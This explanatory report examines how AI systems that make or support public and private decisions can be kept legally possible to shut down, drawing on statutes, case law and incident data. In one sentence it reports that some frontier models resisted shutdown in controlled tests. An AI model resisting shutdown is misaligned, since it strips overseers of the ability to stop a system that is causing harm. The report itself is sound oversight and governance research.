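# Keeping AI systems legally possible to shut down after authority has been delegated to them

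## What it means to delegate authority to an AI system and to take it back

Delegation means giving someone else the power to decide on one's behalf. Legislatures delegate to agencies, ministers to civil servants, and company boards to managers. Governments and companies now delegate some of this power to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which score borrowers, sort benefit claims and rank job applicants. A statute, regulation, internal order or contract, called the delegation instrument, gives each system's outputs their legal or practical effect.

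Taking authority back involves two acts that people easily confuse. Revocation is the legal act of withdrawing the authority. Shutdown means taking the system out of operation, and a suspension is a shutdown meant to be temporary. Either act can happen without the other. A ministry can revoke a system's authority to refuse claims but leave the software running, producing scores that nobody may act on. If an engineer switches the software off while the law still reserves the decision to it, nobody can lawfully decide any claim. Some delegation instruments leave an organisation in that position, with a working off switch that it cannot use lawfully, quickly or at a bearable cost.

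### Advice, adopted decisions and automatic decisions

How much authority a system has in practice depends on what happens between its output and the effect on a person. A housing-benefit office, for example, might use a system to assess claims. If a caseworker reads the file, weighs the system's assessment with the other evidence and then decides, the system has given advice. If the caseworker signs off whatever the system proposes, the caseworker has formally adopted the system's decision. If payments stop automatically when the system refuses a claim, the decision has taken effect without any human act.

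Delegation clearly includes automatic decisions and excludes real advice. Adopted decisions are harder to classify because, on paper, the official makes them. But a caseworker who approves hundreds of assessments a day without opening the files is leaving the judgement to the system and only signing the result. The office's rules won't mention automated decisions, but when the office switches the system off, it will find that none of its staff has been deciding claims.

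US federal policy contains a usable test for whether authority has been delegated to an AI system. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines this as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or safety. A use can meet this definition with or without human oversight of the decision.

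Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, applies this to hiring in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). He calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", meaning that it depends on what actually supplies the justification for the decision. If an official goes through the applicant's documents and reaches a conclusion on them, the official's review supplies the justification. If officials "in practice ratify AI outputs" without looking at the underlying record, the AI supplies it, even if the organisation chart includes a review step. The AI also supplies it when the official's written reasons merely restate the system's, or when nobody can trace a score back to the applicant's answers.

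Kupor's memo offers guidance on only one field and is meant to encourage agencies to use more AI, so it treats most of its examples as not high-impact, provided the official really does the review. It also relies heavily on documentation, which can look complete even when the review was cursory. Still, the question it raises is the right one to ask about any adopted decision.

European judges took a similar line on credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to meet payment obligations and passes the score to lenders, who then decide whether to lend. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the score or the lender's refusal was the "decision" under EU data protection law. It held that producing the score is itself automated decision-making where the lender "draws strongly" on it (the order's wording, as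 reproduced by the law firm Michalsons), even though the lender formally makes the lending decision. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) attributes the result to the German court's description of the facts, in which a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The ruling did not end credit scoring, since the German court still had to settle whether a national exemption permits it, and it does not determine when a public body may delegate.

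### Three conditions for a shutdown

An organisation can shut a system down only if it has the technical means and the legal authority, and can use both without intolerable loss. Debates about "kill switches" are mostly about whether someone has the technical means to cut the system's access, revoke its credentials or halt the servers. This is rarely difficult for an ordinary benefits system, but an AI agent that works through several firms' tools and servers may have to be halted in more than one place.

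An office may be able to switch off an AI system but lack the legal authority to make the system's decisions itself. Suppose the regulation behind the housing-benefit system contains the clause "eligibility shall be determined by the system". When a fault appears, the director of the office can have the system switched off in minutes. But under the clause a caseworker has no power to determine eligibility, so any award or refusal made by hand is open to challenge, while the office still has a duty to pay people who are entitled. The lawful solution is to amend the regulation, which may take months. The clause is an example of entrenchment, which is any legal feature that makes a delegation harder to withdraw than it was to grant. Here the word "shall" entrenches the delegation, very likely without anyone having intended it.

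Now suppose the clause had left the director free to use the system or not. The director would have the technical means and the legal right to switch it off, but might still be unable to do so in practice, because the caseworkers who used to assess claims have left and the paper procedure is six years out of date. The office lacks a fallback, which is the staff, records and procedures that do the work when the system is off. A contract can have the same effect if it charges the full fee for the remaining term or makes the office liable to third parties for an interruption.

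OMB's policy shows how dependence can weaken a duty to stop using an AI system. Agencies must safely discontinue a high-impact use that does not meet a set of minimum practices, such as testing before deployment and continuing monitoring. But an agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice if meeting it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must give written reasons and certify the waiver every year, and can revoke it at any time. Even so, the more an agency's critical work depends on a system, the stronger its case for a waiver from requirements that could otherwise force it to discontinue the system.

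### What stopped harmful systems, and what was missing

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) offers the most direct evidence of which condition fails in practice. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University who also found binding stopping requirements in only seven of forty AI governance instruments, analysed the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the coding scheme, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded the other 1,400 under a fixed protocol. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements by personal review or by rules publicly registered before the full set was resolved. AI was incidental in 187 incidents,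 which left 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, about 80 per cent. That figure includes harms that happened in an instant, such as the 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer, because withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, companies and other private bodies chose to make 76, agencies and executives ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or infrastructure providers made 34 by cutting the system off. The other 32 were technical cutoffs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch.

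Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. A stop was possible in principle in every case. In 340, someone had a stop available and did not use it. The remaining 632 had no stop available, 506 because legal or institutional authority was missing and 126 because the technology was. Perez's example of a legal gap is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending and that American courts used in bail and sentencing decisions. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, and defendants challenged it in court, but no institution was responsible for reviewing, suspending or withdrawing it, and the courts that heard the challenges let its use continue.

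The pattern reverses for physical harms and for agentic systems, meaning those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision.

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent (Perez) | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share where authority was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
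| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The agentic row includes 35 incidents, about half of its technical gaps involve vehicles, and Perez did not preregister this breakdown. These are reasons to be cautious about applying the headline figure to autonomous agents.

Perez acknowledges the study's limits. The database holds reported harms, so a stop that prevented one is unlikely to appear in it. The two models agreed in 80 per cent of incidents on what stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on feasibility. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, 5 needed correcting.

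The largest doubt is about how Perez's protocol classed deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms. It counted them as legal gaps by rule, on the ground that the main things missing were a duty to take the material down and a remedy that works across borders. Someone who gave more weight to the difficulty of screening such content reliably would call many of these cases technical. Perez's own check reverses only the 78 cases settled by a tie-breaking rule, which lowers the legal share from 80 per cent to as little as 68 per cent.

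The convention extends beyond those 78, however. By Perez's count, both models cited it in their reasons for 249 of the 506 legal gaps, and at least one model did so for 404. Without the 249, legal gaps make up 67 per cent of the remaining cases (257 of 383). Without all 404, they make up 45 per cent (102 of 228). Some of those cases might well have been classed as legal gaps without the convention, so the lower figure is probably too low. Still, outside platform content, it is safer to conclude that missing authority is a common reason why nobody stops a harmful system, but perhaps not the main one.

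Perez's legal gap also differs from entrenchment. In most of the 506 cases, nobody had a stop power (legal authority to order or carry out a shutdown) over an operator that was content to keep its system running. Entrenchment prevents an operator that wants to stop from doing so, and the coding scheme has no separate category for it. The study therefore supports the general claim that a working switch is often not enough, but it doesn't estimate how many delegations are entrenched.

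Some frontier models have resisted being shut down in controlled tests, including experiments by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish that Perez cites. So although a lawful shutdown requires legal authority, having that authority does not guarantee that the shutdown will succeed.

### How much the US government already uses AI

Federal agencies in the United States must list their uses of AI every year, under an executive order of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. OMB combines the lists in the *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, which it released on 14 April 2026. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives the totals: 3,611 uses, of which agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818. Agencies classed 445 as high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which puts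 growth over 2024 at 69 per cent. (Global Government Forum reports 105 per cent because it starts from an earlier and lower count for 2024.)

These numbers count "use cases", which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines as scenarios in which AI serves an agency's work, so one entry may be a small pilot and the next a system that affects thousands of people. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting. Some of the growth reflects better record-keeping. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, but according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the agency said that its reporting had changed and its actual use had not changed much. About 9 per cent of the entries are retired uses, so agencies do drop AI projects in the ordinary course of business.

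Many of the AI uses in operation are close to decisions about people. Brookings counts 17 uses at the Social Security Administration that support services and benefits processing, 170 at the Justice Department that support law enforcement, and 166 in health and medical services at Veterans Affairs. Contractors helped develop 72 per cent of the deployed uses for which agencies described the development, so a vendor's contract will often be among the documents that govern a shutdown. In May 2026, however, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter judged in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that AI had yet to transform how the executive branch works. Nearly 60 per cent of the uses with a known status were still in pilot or an earlier stage, so agencies can still settle the terms for withdrawing those systems before anyone depends on them.

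The high-impact count probably understates delegation because it can leave out adopted decisions. Agencies listed 110 uses in categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact but judged that these uses were not, in many cases because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, thought some officials could use it as a loophole. In April 2026 agencies had to make certain high-impact uses comply with the minimum practices or stop them. Around that date several agencies edited their inventories, in some cases removing the high-impact label. Removing the label may correct an honest mistake, but it also removes the duty to stop a use that doesn't comply.

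The entries seldom show an outsider which of the 445 uses an agency could lawfully stop tomorrow. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) notes that the descriptions are typically one sentence long, and Brookings found some required risk information missing for more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses. OMB's form has fields for the vendor's name and, for deployed high-impact uses, whether the system has an appropriate fail-safe. It has no field for the statute, rule or contract that gives the outputs their effect, or for the official who may withdraw that effect, so an outsider has to find those legal instruments separately.

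## Finding where the system's authority comes from and who can revoke it

A review should begin by listing the decisions the system makes, because one system often makes several kinds and each may be authorized by a different instrument. The housing-benefit system might refuse claims under a regulation, rank waiting cases under a staff manual, and seek repayment of overpayments under a contract with its provider, the firm that developed and supplies it. The director could stop the ranking the same day by changing the manual, but stopping the refusals might require a new regulation.

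For each kind of decision, the reviewer records whom the law empowers to decide, which document provides for the system's use, and whether it permits or requires that use. The reviewer also records who can withdraw the system's authority and by what act. If nobody can find a document that provides for its use, the system may be deciding cases without lawful authority, and the office should find that out before a claimant challenges a decision.

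An exchange in the Australian Senate shows how to trace a system's authority to its source. In October 2012 Senator Cash asked for the legal authority behind SkillSelect, the online service that invites skilled workers to apply for visas. The immigration department answered that one part of the Migration Act gives the minister the power to issue invitations, and that section 495A lets the minister arrange for computer programs to exercise powers of that kind (Parliament of Australia, *Question Taken on Notice*, 2012). A shutdown review would then establish who could end the arrangement.

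### The ladder of instruments

An AI system's authority can come from a source as low as a staff manual or as high as a constitution. The higher the source, the fewer people can revoke the authority and the longer they usually take.

| Source of the authority | Who can usually revoke it | Revoking act |
|---|---|---|
| Internal order, manual or written delegation | The official who issued it, a successor or a superior | A new written order |
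| Contract | The party that gave the authority | Notice to the party that holds it |
| Regulation | The agency or minister that made it | Rescission (the maker's repeal of its own rule), usually through a formal procedure |
| Statute | The legislature | An amending or repealing statute |
| Constitution | Whoever holds the power to amend it | A constitutional amendment |

An official's direction cannot override a requirement set by a higher legal authority. The Migration Act, in the May 2026 text on the Federal Register of Legislation (2026), lets the minister give officials written directions that they must follow, but not directions inconsistent with the Act or its regulations. The minister could therefore direct officials to stop using a program that the Act only permits, but if the Act required the program, the direction would have no effect and Parliament would have to amend the Act.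 A reviewer should first check whether the law uses "may", "shall" or "must".

Contracts don't fit neatly on the ladder, because they cannot give a public body powers that the law withholds but can add obligations to powers it already has. A statute might let an agency choose whether to use a system, while the agency's contract commits it to sending every case through that system for five years. The review then has two entries for that decision, the statute and the contract, and the agency has to deal with both.

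The system's authority can also grow after the reviewer has traced it. Section 495A applies to provisions called the "designated migration law", and the minister can add to them by legislative instrument, without a new Act. A reviewer who read only the Act could miss decisions that a later instrument allows to be automated.

The person named to revoke a system's authority may answer to somebody else. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) recounts how the US Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The decision doesn't give the president the agencies' rulemaking powers, so if a commission has authorised a system by regulation, the commission still has to rescind the regulation. But a president who wants the system stopped can now put more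 pressure on commissioners who refuse.

### Software holds no authority of its own

In law, an agent is a person, unlike the AI systems people call "agents". The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the rules of agency in American common law. The Restatement is a scholarly summary that courts often follow, not a statute. It defines agency as a relationship in which two people, the principal and the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Agents owe their principals loyalty, can resign, and lose their authority when they have notice that the principal has revoked it.

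A program can carry out instructions, but it cannot consent or owe a duty in the legal sense. If a manufacturer's purchasing system orders steel, the authority to buy belongs to the manufacturer, to the employee in charge of purchasing, or to a provider hired to buy for the manufacturer. This holds unless a legislature makes the system a legal person. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies agency law to AI systems as a framework for spotting problems such as hidden information and disloyalty, and for designing rules to deal with them. Using the framework this way does not require the software to hold any authority.

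A revocation therefore has to reach a person. If the manufacturer runs the purchasing system itself, it can withdraw the responsible employee's authority to buy through the system. If a provider runs the system on the manufacturer's behalf, the manufacturer sends the notice to the provider. The provider may have hired another firm to do part of the buying. Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint such a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. So the reviewer should find out who else is acting and with whose permission.

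Private law starts from a rule that favours shutdown. Under section 3.10, a principal can revoke an agent's authority "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. Suppose a retailer signs a contract promising that a pricing firm's system will set its prices for three years, and the contract calls this authority irrevocable. The retailer can still revoke it next week, and the firm's actual authority ends when the firm has notice. The retailer may owe damages for breach, and outsiders who haven't heard of the revocation may still be able to rely on the firm's apparent authority.

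The main exception is a power given as security, which section 3.12 defines as a power held for the benefit of its holder or a third person, to protect a property right or secure the performance of a duty. Suppose the pricing firm also lends the retailer money. In return the retailer lets the firm sell its stock, through the same automated system, if the loan goes unpaid. This power exists to protect the lender, so the retailer cannot end it by giving notice. It ends when the retailer repays the debt, when using the power becomes illegal or impossible, or when the lender gives it up. (Irrevocable proxies to vote shares follow similar rules.)

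A power of this kind must secure a debt, title or other duty apart from the ordinary duties between principal and agent, so calling a power "irrevocable" is not enough. The exception applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a borrower can negotiate a right to revoke when the power is created. Afterwards, the borrower needs the lender's cooperation to get that right.

Local statutes may word these rules differently. California's Civil Code, in the 2010 version published by Justia, makes an agent's power revocable unless it is "coupled with an interest in the subject of the agency". A reviewer who finds a loan, lien or profit share alongside an AI services contract should get advice on whether the provider holds such an interest.

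### What public bodies may hand to outsiders

A company can normally appoint anyone it likes to act for it, but a public body has only the powers the law gives it and is often not allowed to pass them on. Passing on delegated authority is called subdelegation.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, had let state commissions decide whether rivals needed access to certain parts of the established phone companies' networks. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington held that agency officials may generally subdelegate to their own subordinates unless Congress intended otherwise. To subdelegate to outsiders, whether private or public, an agency needs affirmative evidence that Congress authorised it. The judges worried that accountability blurs when the body Congress chose no longer makes the decision. They accepted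 that outsiders may collect facts and give advice, provided the agency makes the final decision itself rather than merely rubber-stamping theirs.

The Supreme Court considered a private adviser of this sort in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A non-profit company helps run the fund that subsidises phone and internet service, and prepares the financial projections the FCC uses to set the levy on carriers. The Court upheld the arrangement because the company is subordinate to the FCC, which can reject or change its figures. Caputo notes that the Court also declined to revive the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much power Congress may hand to agencies.

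The final say that satisfied the Court may be weak in practice, because under the FCC's rules the projections and the levy count as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days. An agency that copied this model for an AI system would keep the legal power to decide otherwise, but it might soon have nobody who knew how to use it. The formal test might miss that problem, but Kupor's test for hiring would catch it because it depends on what actually supplies the justification for a decision.

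Neither case concerned software, so applying them to AI is partly guesswork. An agency has a good argument that a system its own staff configure and run is just a tool. The argument weakens if a provider sets the thresholds, changes the model when it likes and can refuse to override a result, because an outside company then controls the outcome. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) uses the same body of law to argue for delegating to AI only for specific and limited purposes. In one example, an AI proposes a risk threshold that an accountable human might still have to accept or reject. The paper presents these lessons as preliminary.

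An unlawful subdelegation is not entrenched, but a court may set aside the system's decisions, and the agency may have to stop using the system at an inconvenient time. The reviewer should therefore flag doubtful authority even when everyone is content for the system to keep running.

British government departments start from the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 case in which the owners of a food factory challenged its wartime requisition. They objected that an official, not the minister, had made the decision. The Court of Appeal held that an official's decision is, constitutionally, the minister's own, because ministers cannot personally do everything Parliament assigns them and they answer to Parliament for what their officials do. No delegation takes place, so there is usually no legal instrument to revoke. A minister who loses confidence in one official can give the work to another.

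The principle depends on the relationship between ministers and civil servants, and a computer is not a civil servant. Courts might one day extend it to software, but this is uncertain. A department that wants a computer to make decisions is much safer with a statute that allows it.

### Statutes that let a computer decide

Several countries have such statutes. Their wording determines whether officials could take over if the system were shut down, and whether they could correct decisions it had already made.

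| Country and rule | Can an official decide instead of the system? | Can an official change the system's decision afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Social Security Act 1998, section 2 | Yes | Yes, under the Act's rules for revising and superseding decisions |
| Australia: Migration Act, sections 495A and 495B | Yes | Under section 495B, only after a certified malfunction and only in the applicant's favour |
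| Germany: Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG), section 35a | Yes | Yes, under the general rules for withdrawing administrative acts |
| France: Constitutional Council ruling of 2018 | Yes | Yes, and on an administrative appeal the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone |

The British wording is the simplest to work with. Under section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, in the text current to 1 August 2026, benefit decisions may be made "not only by an officer" acting under the Secretary of State's authority "but also" by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible. Because the computer is an additional route to a decision, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could switch it off and officers could make the same decisions the same day without any change in the law. The section also covers a contractor's computer if the contractor could have made the decision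 itself, so tracing a system's authority may lead to a service contract.

A department may have the power to automate decisions without using it. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) records the DWP's position at the time that it made no automated decisions and used automation only for rule-based steps in the process. The section also may not protect every later use. An article in *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, points out that the section presumes human responsibility for the computer and dates from long before large language models. The article warns that without real oversight, a department may be delegating unlawfully or fettering its discretion by applying a rigid rule where the law expects it to judge each case. More recently, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's general restrictions on decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but it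 still lets people affected by a significant decision obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions "under the Minister's control", and treats those decisions as the minister's own. LSJ, a lawyers' magazine, dates the section to 2001. The minister "may" make such an arrangement, and nothing in the section obliges the minister to continue it. Officials with a written delegation can decide visa applications themselves.

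That last provision fills a gap exposed by *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Australia. Joseph Pintarich owed about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, which he had applied to have cancelled. A tax officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. The letter said the tax office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, described as including interest. Pintarich showed it to a bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then said he still owed most of the interest.

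Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that to decide to cancel the interest, an officer had to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision, even if the letter appeared to promise a cancellation. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must recognise that "technology has altered how decisions are in fact made". He argued that an agency should not be able to disown what looks to everyone like its decision because of what was or wasn't in an officer's mind. In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

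*Pintarich* concerned a badly chosen template rather than a system built to decide cases, and the majority described its facts as unusual. But on the same reasoning, if an agency automates without a statute like section 495A, its system's outputs may not be decisions. There would then be no authority to revoke, and people who had relied on the system's letters would be left in Pintarich's position. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, saw the case as raising the question of whether traditional doctrines still suit automated government.

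The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises agencies that a system which makes administrative decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority, and that the legislation must name someone, by position or title, as ultimately responsible for those decisions. It also advises that agencies should consult the Attorney-General's Department before automating decisions that involve discretion or judgement. The note is guidance rather than law, but a reviewer can use it as a checklist, and the office-holder it requires is an obvious candidate to hold the power to revoke the system's authority.

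Australian law gives the minister less power to reverse the program's decisions than to stop the program. Under section 495B, the minister may substitute a new decision only if a certificate states that the program "was not functioning correctly" and the new decision is more favourable to the applicant. The minister has no duty to consider doing so. If the program works as its designers intended but they misunderstood the visa rules, it has arguably not malfunctioned, so section 495B may not help the people wrongly refused visas. Even if the minister stopped the program that day, thousands of bad decisions could remain. Applicants might succeed in challenging them through a tribunal or a court, but only one case at a time.

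In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated administrative act only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Section 35a does not authorise any particular system, so a reviewer tracing a system's authority has to find that other provision, which is also the one to amend or repeal. Where an agency uses automation, section 24 requires it to consider relevant facts from the person concerned that the automatic process would miss, so in practice it needs staff who can handle such cases. The reviewer should check both sections for later amendments before relying on them.

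In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation against the constitution, upheld a law allowing individual administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm. It relied on the law's safeguards, including the rule about appeals, and added that the authority responsible must have enough command of the algorithm and its changes to explain to a person in detail how it was applied. An algorithm that can revise its own rules therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision unless the authority controls and validates the revisions. This requirement is constitutional, so Parliament cannot waive it by ordinary statute. For a system that keeps learning after deployment, the reviewer should find out who approves each change and whether that person can refuse one.

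Caputo proposes a related measure for the United States, a "material-model-change trigger" that would specify when updating an AI system amounts to amending the rule it applies and so requires a new procedure. This would prevent a provider from rewriting the rule through a software update. Depending on which updates it covered, it might also slow down an urgent correction, which is a reason to exempt suspensions.

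All four enabling rules leave an official free to decide, but other provisions can remove that freedom. The Migration Act allows regulations under which the minister must obtain an assessment from a specified person or organisation before deciding whether a visa applicant meets a criterion. The regulations can require the minister "to have regard to" the assessment, which leaves the minister free to disagree with it. They can instead require the minister to take it "to be correct", in which case whoever produces the assessment settles the point it assesses, although the minister still signs the decision. If an organisation uses an AI system to produce the assessment, a reviewer who looked only at the section on computer programs would miss the delegation.

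Critics believe that something similar has happened in Australian social services. Kate Chaney MP's *Safeguards Are Urgently Needed to Prevent a Robodebt Repeat* (2026) argues that new tools in aged care and disability support give humans little capacity to override a program's decision. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) claims that even a reviewer or tribunal can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. Both are campaigning pieces, and confirming their claims would require reading the rules behind each tool. If they are right, switching such a tool off could leave nobody with the power to decide, as in the housing-benefit example.

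In 2023, after the Robodebt scheme had unlawfully pursued hundreds of thousands of people for debts, an Australian royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation. The government has since asked the Attorney-General to develop one for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September 2026, Kate Chaney MP introduced a private member's bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, to create a mandatory framework sooner. The government is unlikely to support it while its own consultations continue, according to a news report reproduced by Chaney (2026). Until a framework is in place, anyone reviewing an Australian system has to read its enabling statute, and the regulations under it, one provision at a time.

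## Checking whether statutes and administrative law would block a shutdown

The person who can revoke a system's authority may not be able to do it in time. An agency head with the power to repeal a rule may still face a year of procedure, or an injunction won by a company that profits from the system. Most of the useful cases come from American courts, and few concern software, so a reviewer has to reason from cases about oil rigs, seat belts and immigration.

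### Wording that leaves nobody else to decide

Arizona law has come close to the housing-benefit example, in which only the system could produce the legal result. Since 2008 it has required employers to verify every new employee "through the e-verify program", a federal online service that compares a worker's details with government records. E-Verify is a database check, not AI, but a legislature could require the use of an AI system in the same way. When federal funding lapsed in December 2018, the service went offline for about five weeks. Federal officials suspended their own deadline for running the checks, but they had no power to suspend Arizona's statute.

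The outage did little damage because Arizona requires the check after the employer has hired someone. Employers kept hiring and caught up on the checks later. If the statute had made a successful check a condition of hiring, no employer in Arizona could lawfully have hired anyone for five weeks. So a reviewer who finds mandatory wording should also ask whether the system's output must come before the legal effect or may follow it.

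A definition can also make using the system mandatory. If a regulation defines an eligible person as "a person whom the system has assessed as eligible", officials cannot use any discretion the operative clauses give them. A deadline can have the same effect less visibly, for instance where a statute requires the office to answer within an hour and a caseworker needs a day.

An official who finds such wording during an emergency has few good options. Ministers and agency heads generally cannot suspend a statute because it has become inconvenient, a rule that dates in England from the Bill of Rights of 1689. A court might excuse an office for failing to comply because its servers burned down, but it would probably be less likely to excuse one that switched the system off on purpose.

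### Repealing the rule behind the system

In the United States, an agency must repeal a regulation by the same procedure that the Administrative Procedure Act required for making it, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). For a binding regulation, this normally means notice and comment: the agency publishes a proposal, invites comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later.

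The Labor Department had only changed its interpretation of an overtime regulation. It had not needed notice and comment to issue the old interpretation, so it did not need them to withdraw it. An agency can withdraw guidance behind an AI system just as quickly. But if the reviewer finds that the agency once published a proposal and took comments, withdrawal probably requires notice and comment too.

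Even when an agency can act quickly, it must still give adequate reasons. In 1981 the federal road-safety agency rescinded a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because carmakers planned to fit belts that people could detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set the rescission aside because the agency had not considered requiring airbags instead.

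*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) adds a requirement to consider reliance, meaning what people have done because they expected a policy to continue. In 2012 the department created a programme by memorandum that protected people brought to the country as children from deportation and let them work. It ended the programme in 2017, also by memorandum. All parties agreed that it had the power to do so, but the Court held the rescission unlawful because the department had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits, and had ignored the reliance of the roughly 700,000 people who had enrolled, studied and taken jobs under the programme. The department could have decided that other interests outweighed theirs, but it had to address the question when it acted, and the Court refused to consider reasons that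 a later secretary supplied.

The agencies in *State Farm* and *Regents* both failed to consider an intermediate option. For an AI system, these options are fairly predictable: suspending its refusals but keeping its awards, returning to an earlier version, or having staff check every case. A stop memorandum is much harder to attack if the agency uses a few sentences of it to explain why these options would not work and who the stop will harm.

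An agency in a hurry may be tempted to have an AI write its reasons for a shutdown. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gave ChatGPT descriptions of humanities grants, asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and adopted the answers as grounds for cancelling more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026 a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional. The government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had only provided context. The court replied that the classifications were the government's own, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. The case was about free speech and equal protection, not rescission, but an agency that adopts AI-written reasons for a shutdown should expect to be held responsible for them too.

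There is no standard figure for how long a rescission takes. Caputo cites the recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles, which took three years to change one number and involved 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in 2012 that workplace safety and health standards had taken more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Both fields are contested and involve extensive scientific records. Repealing one clause about a benefits system should go faster, but less than a year would be an optimistic estimate for a binding regulation.

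The Act lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", where the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts read this exception narrowly. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted it for a rule on revoking the certificates of pilots whom the government considered security threats. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the same court rejected it for a rule that would have helped one engine maker stay in business while its engines missed an emissions limit. Shutting down a system that is wrongly cutting off people's income looks closer to *Jifry*. But the agency's case weakens if it has known about the fault for six months, because courts dislike urgency that an agency created by waiting.

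Calling the measure a suspension doesn't avoid the problem. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to pause parts of a methane rule for 90 days while it reconsidered them, and the same appeals court treated the pause as equivalent to amending or revoking the rule. The agency avoids the procedure only if the regulation merely permits the system. (Permission has traps of its own, since some licences outlive their expiry date while a renewal is pending.)

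### Courts that halt the stop

An agency with clear authority to order an emergency stop can still initially lose in court if it does not explain the order. A well-documented example followed the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, which killed 11 workers and started an oil leak that lasted almost three months. The Fifth Circuit recounts the dispute in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013).

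President Obama gave the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, 30 days to report on new safety measures. The report of 27 May recommended a six-month moratorium on new deepwater drilling, but only in its executive summary, with nothing in the body to support it. It also described its recommendations as peer-reviewed by seven experts, five of whom had never reviewed or agreed to the moratorium. Salazar ordered the moratorium the next day. His department told the operators of 33 wells to halt and stopped considering new applications to drill in water deeper than 500 feet.

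Hornbeck Offshore, whose vessels served nearly all of those operators, sued on 7 June with about 40 other companies. On 22 June, District Judge Martin Feldman barred the department from enforcing the moratorium. He thought the companies were likely to prove it was arbitrary, because the department had not explained why one blowout justified stopping every other deepwater rig.

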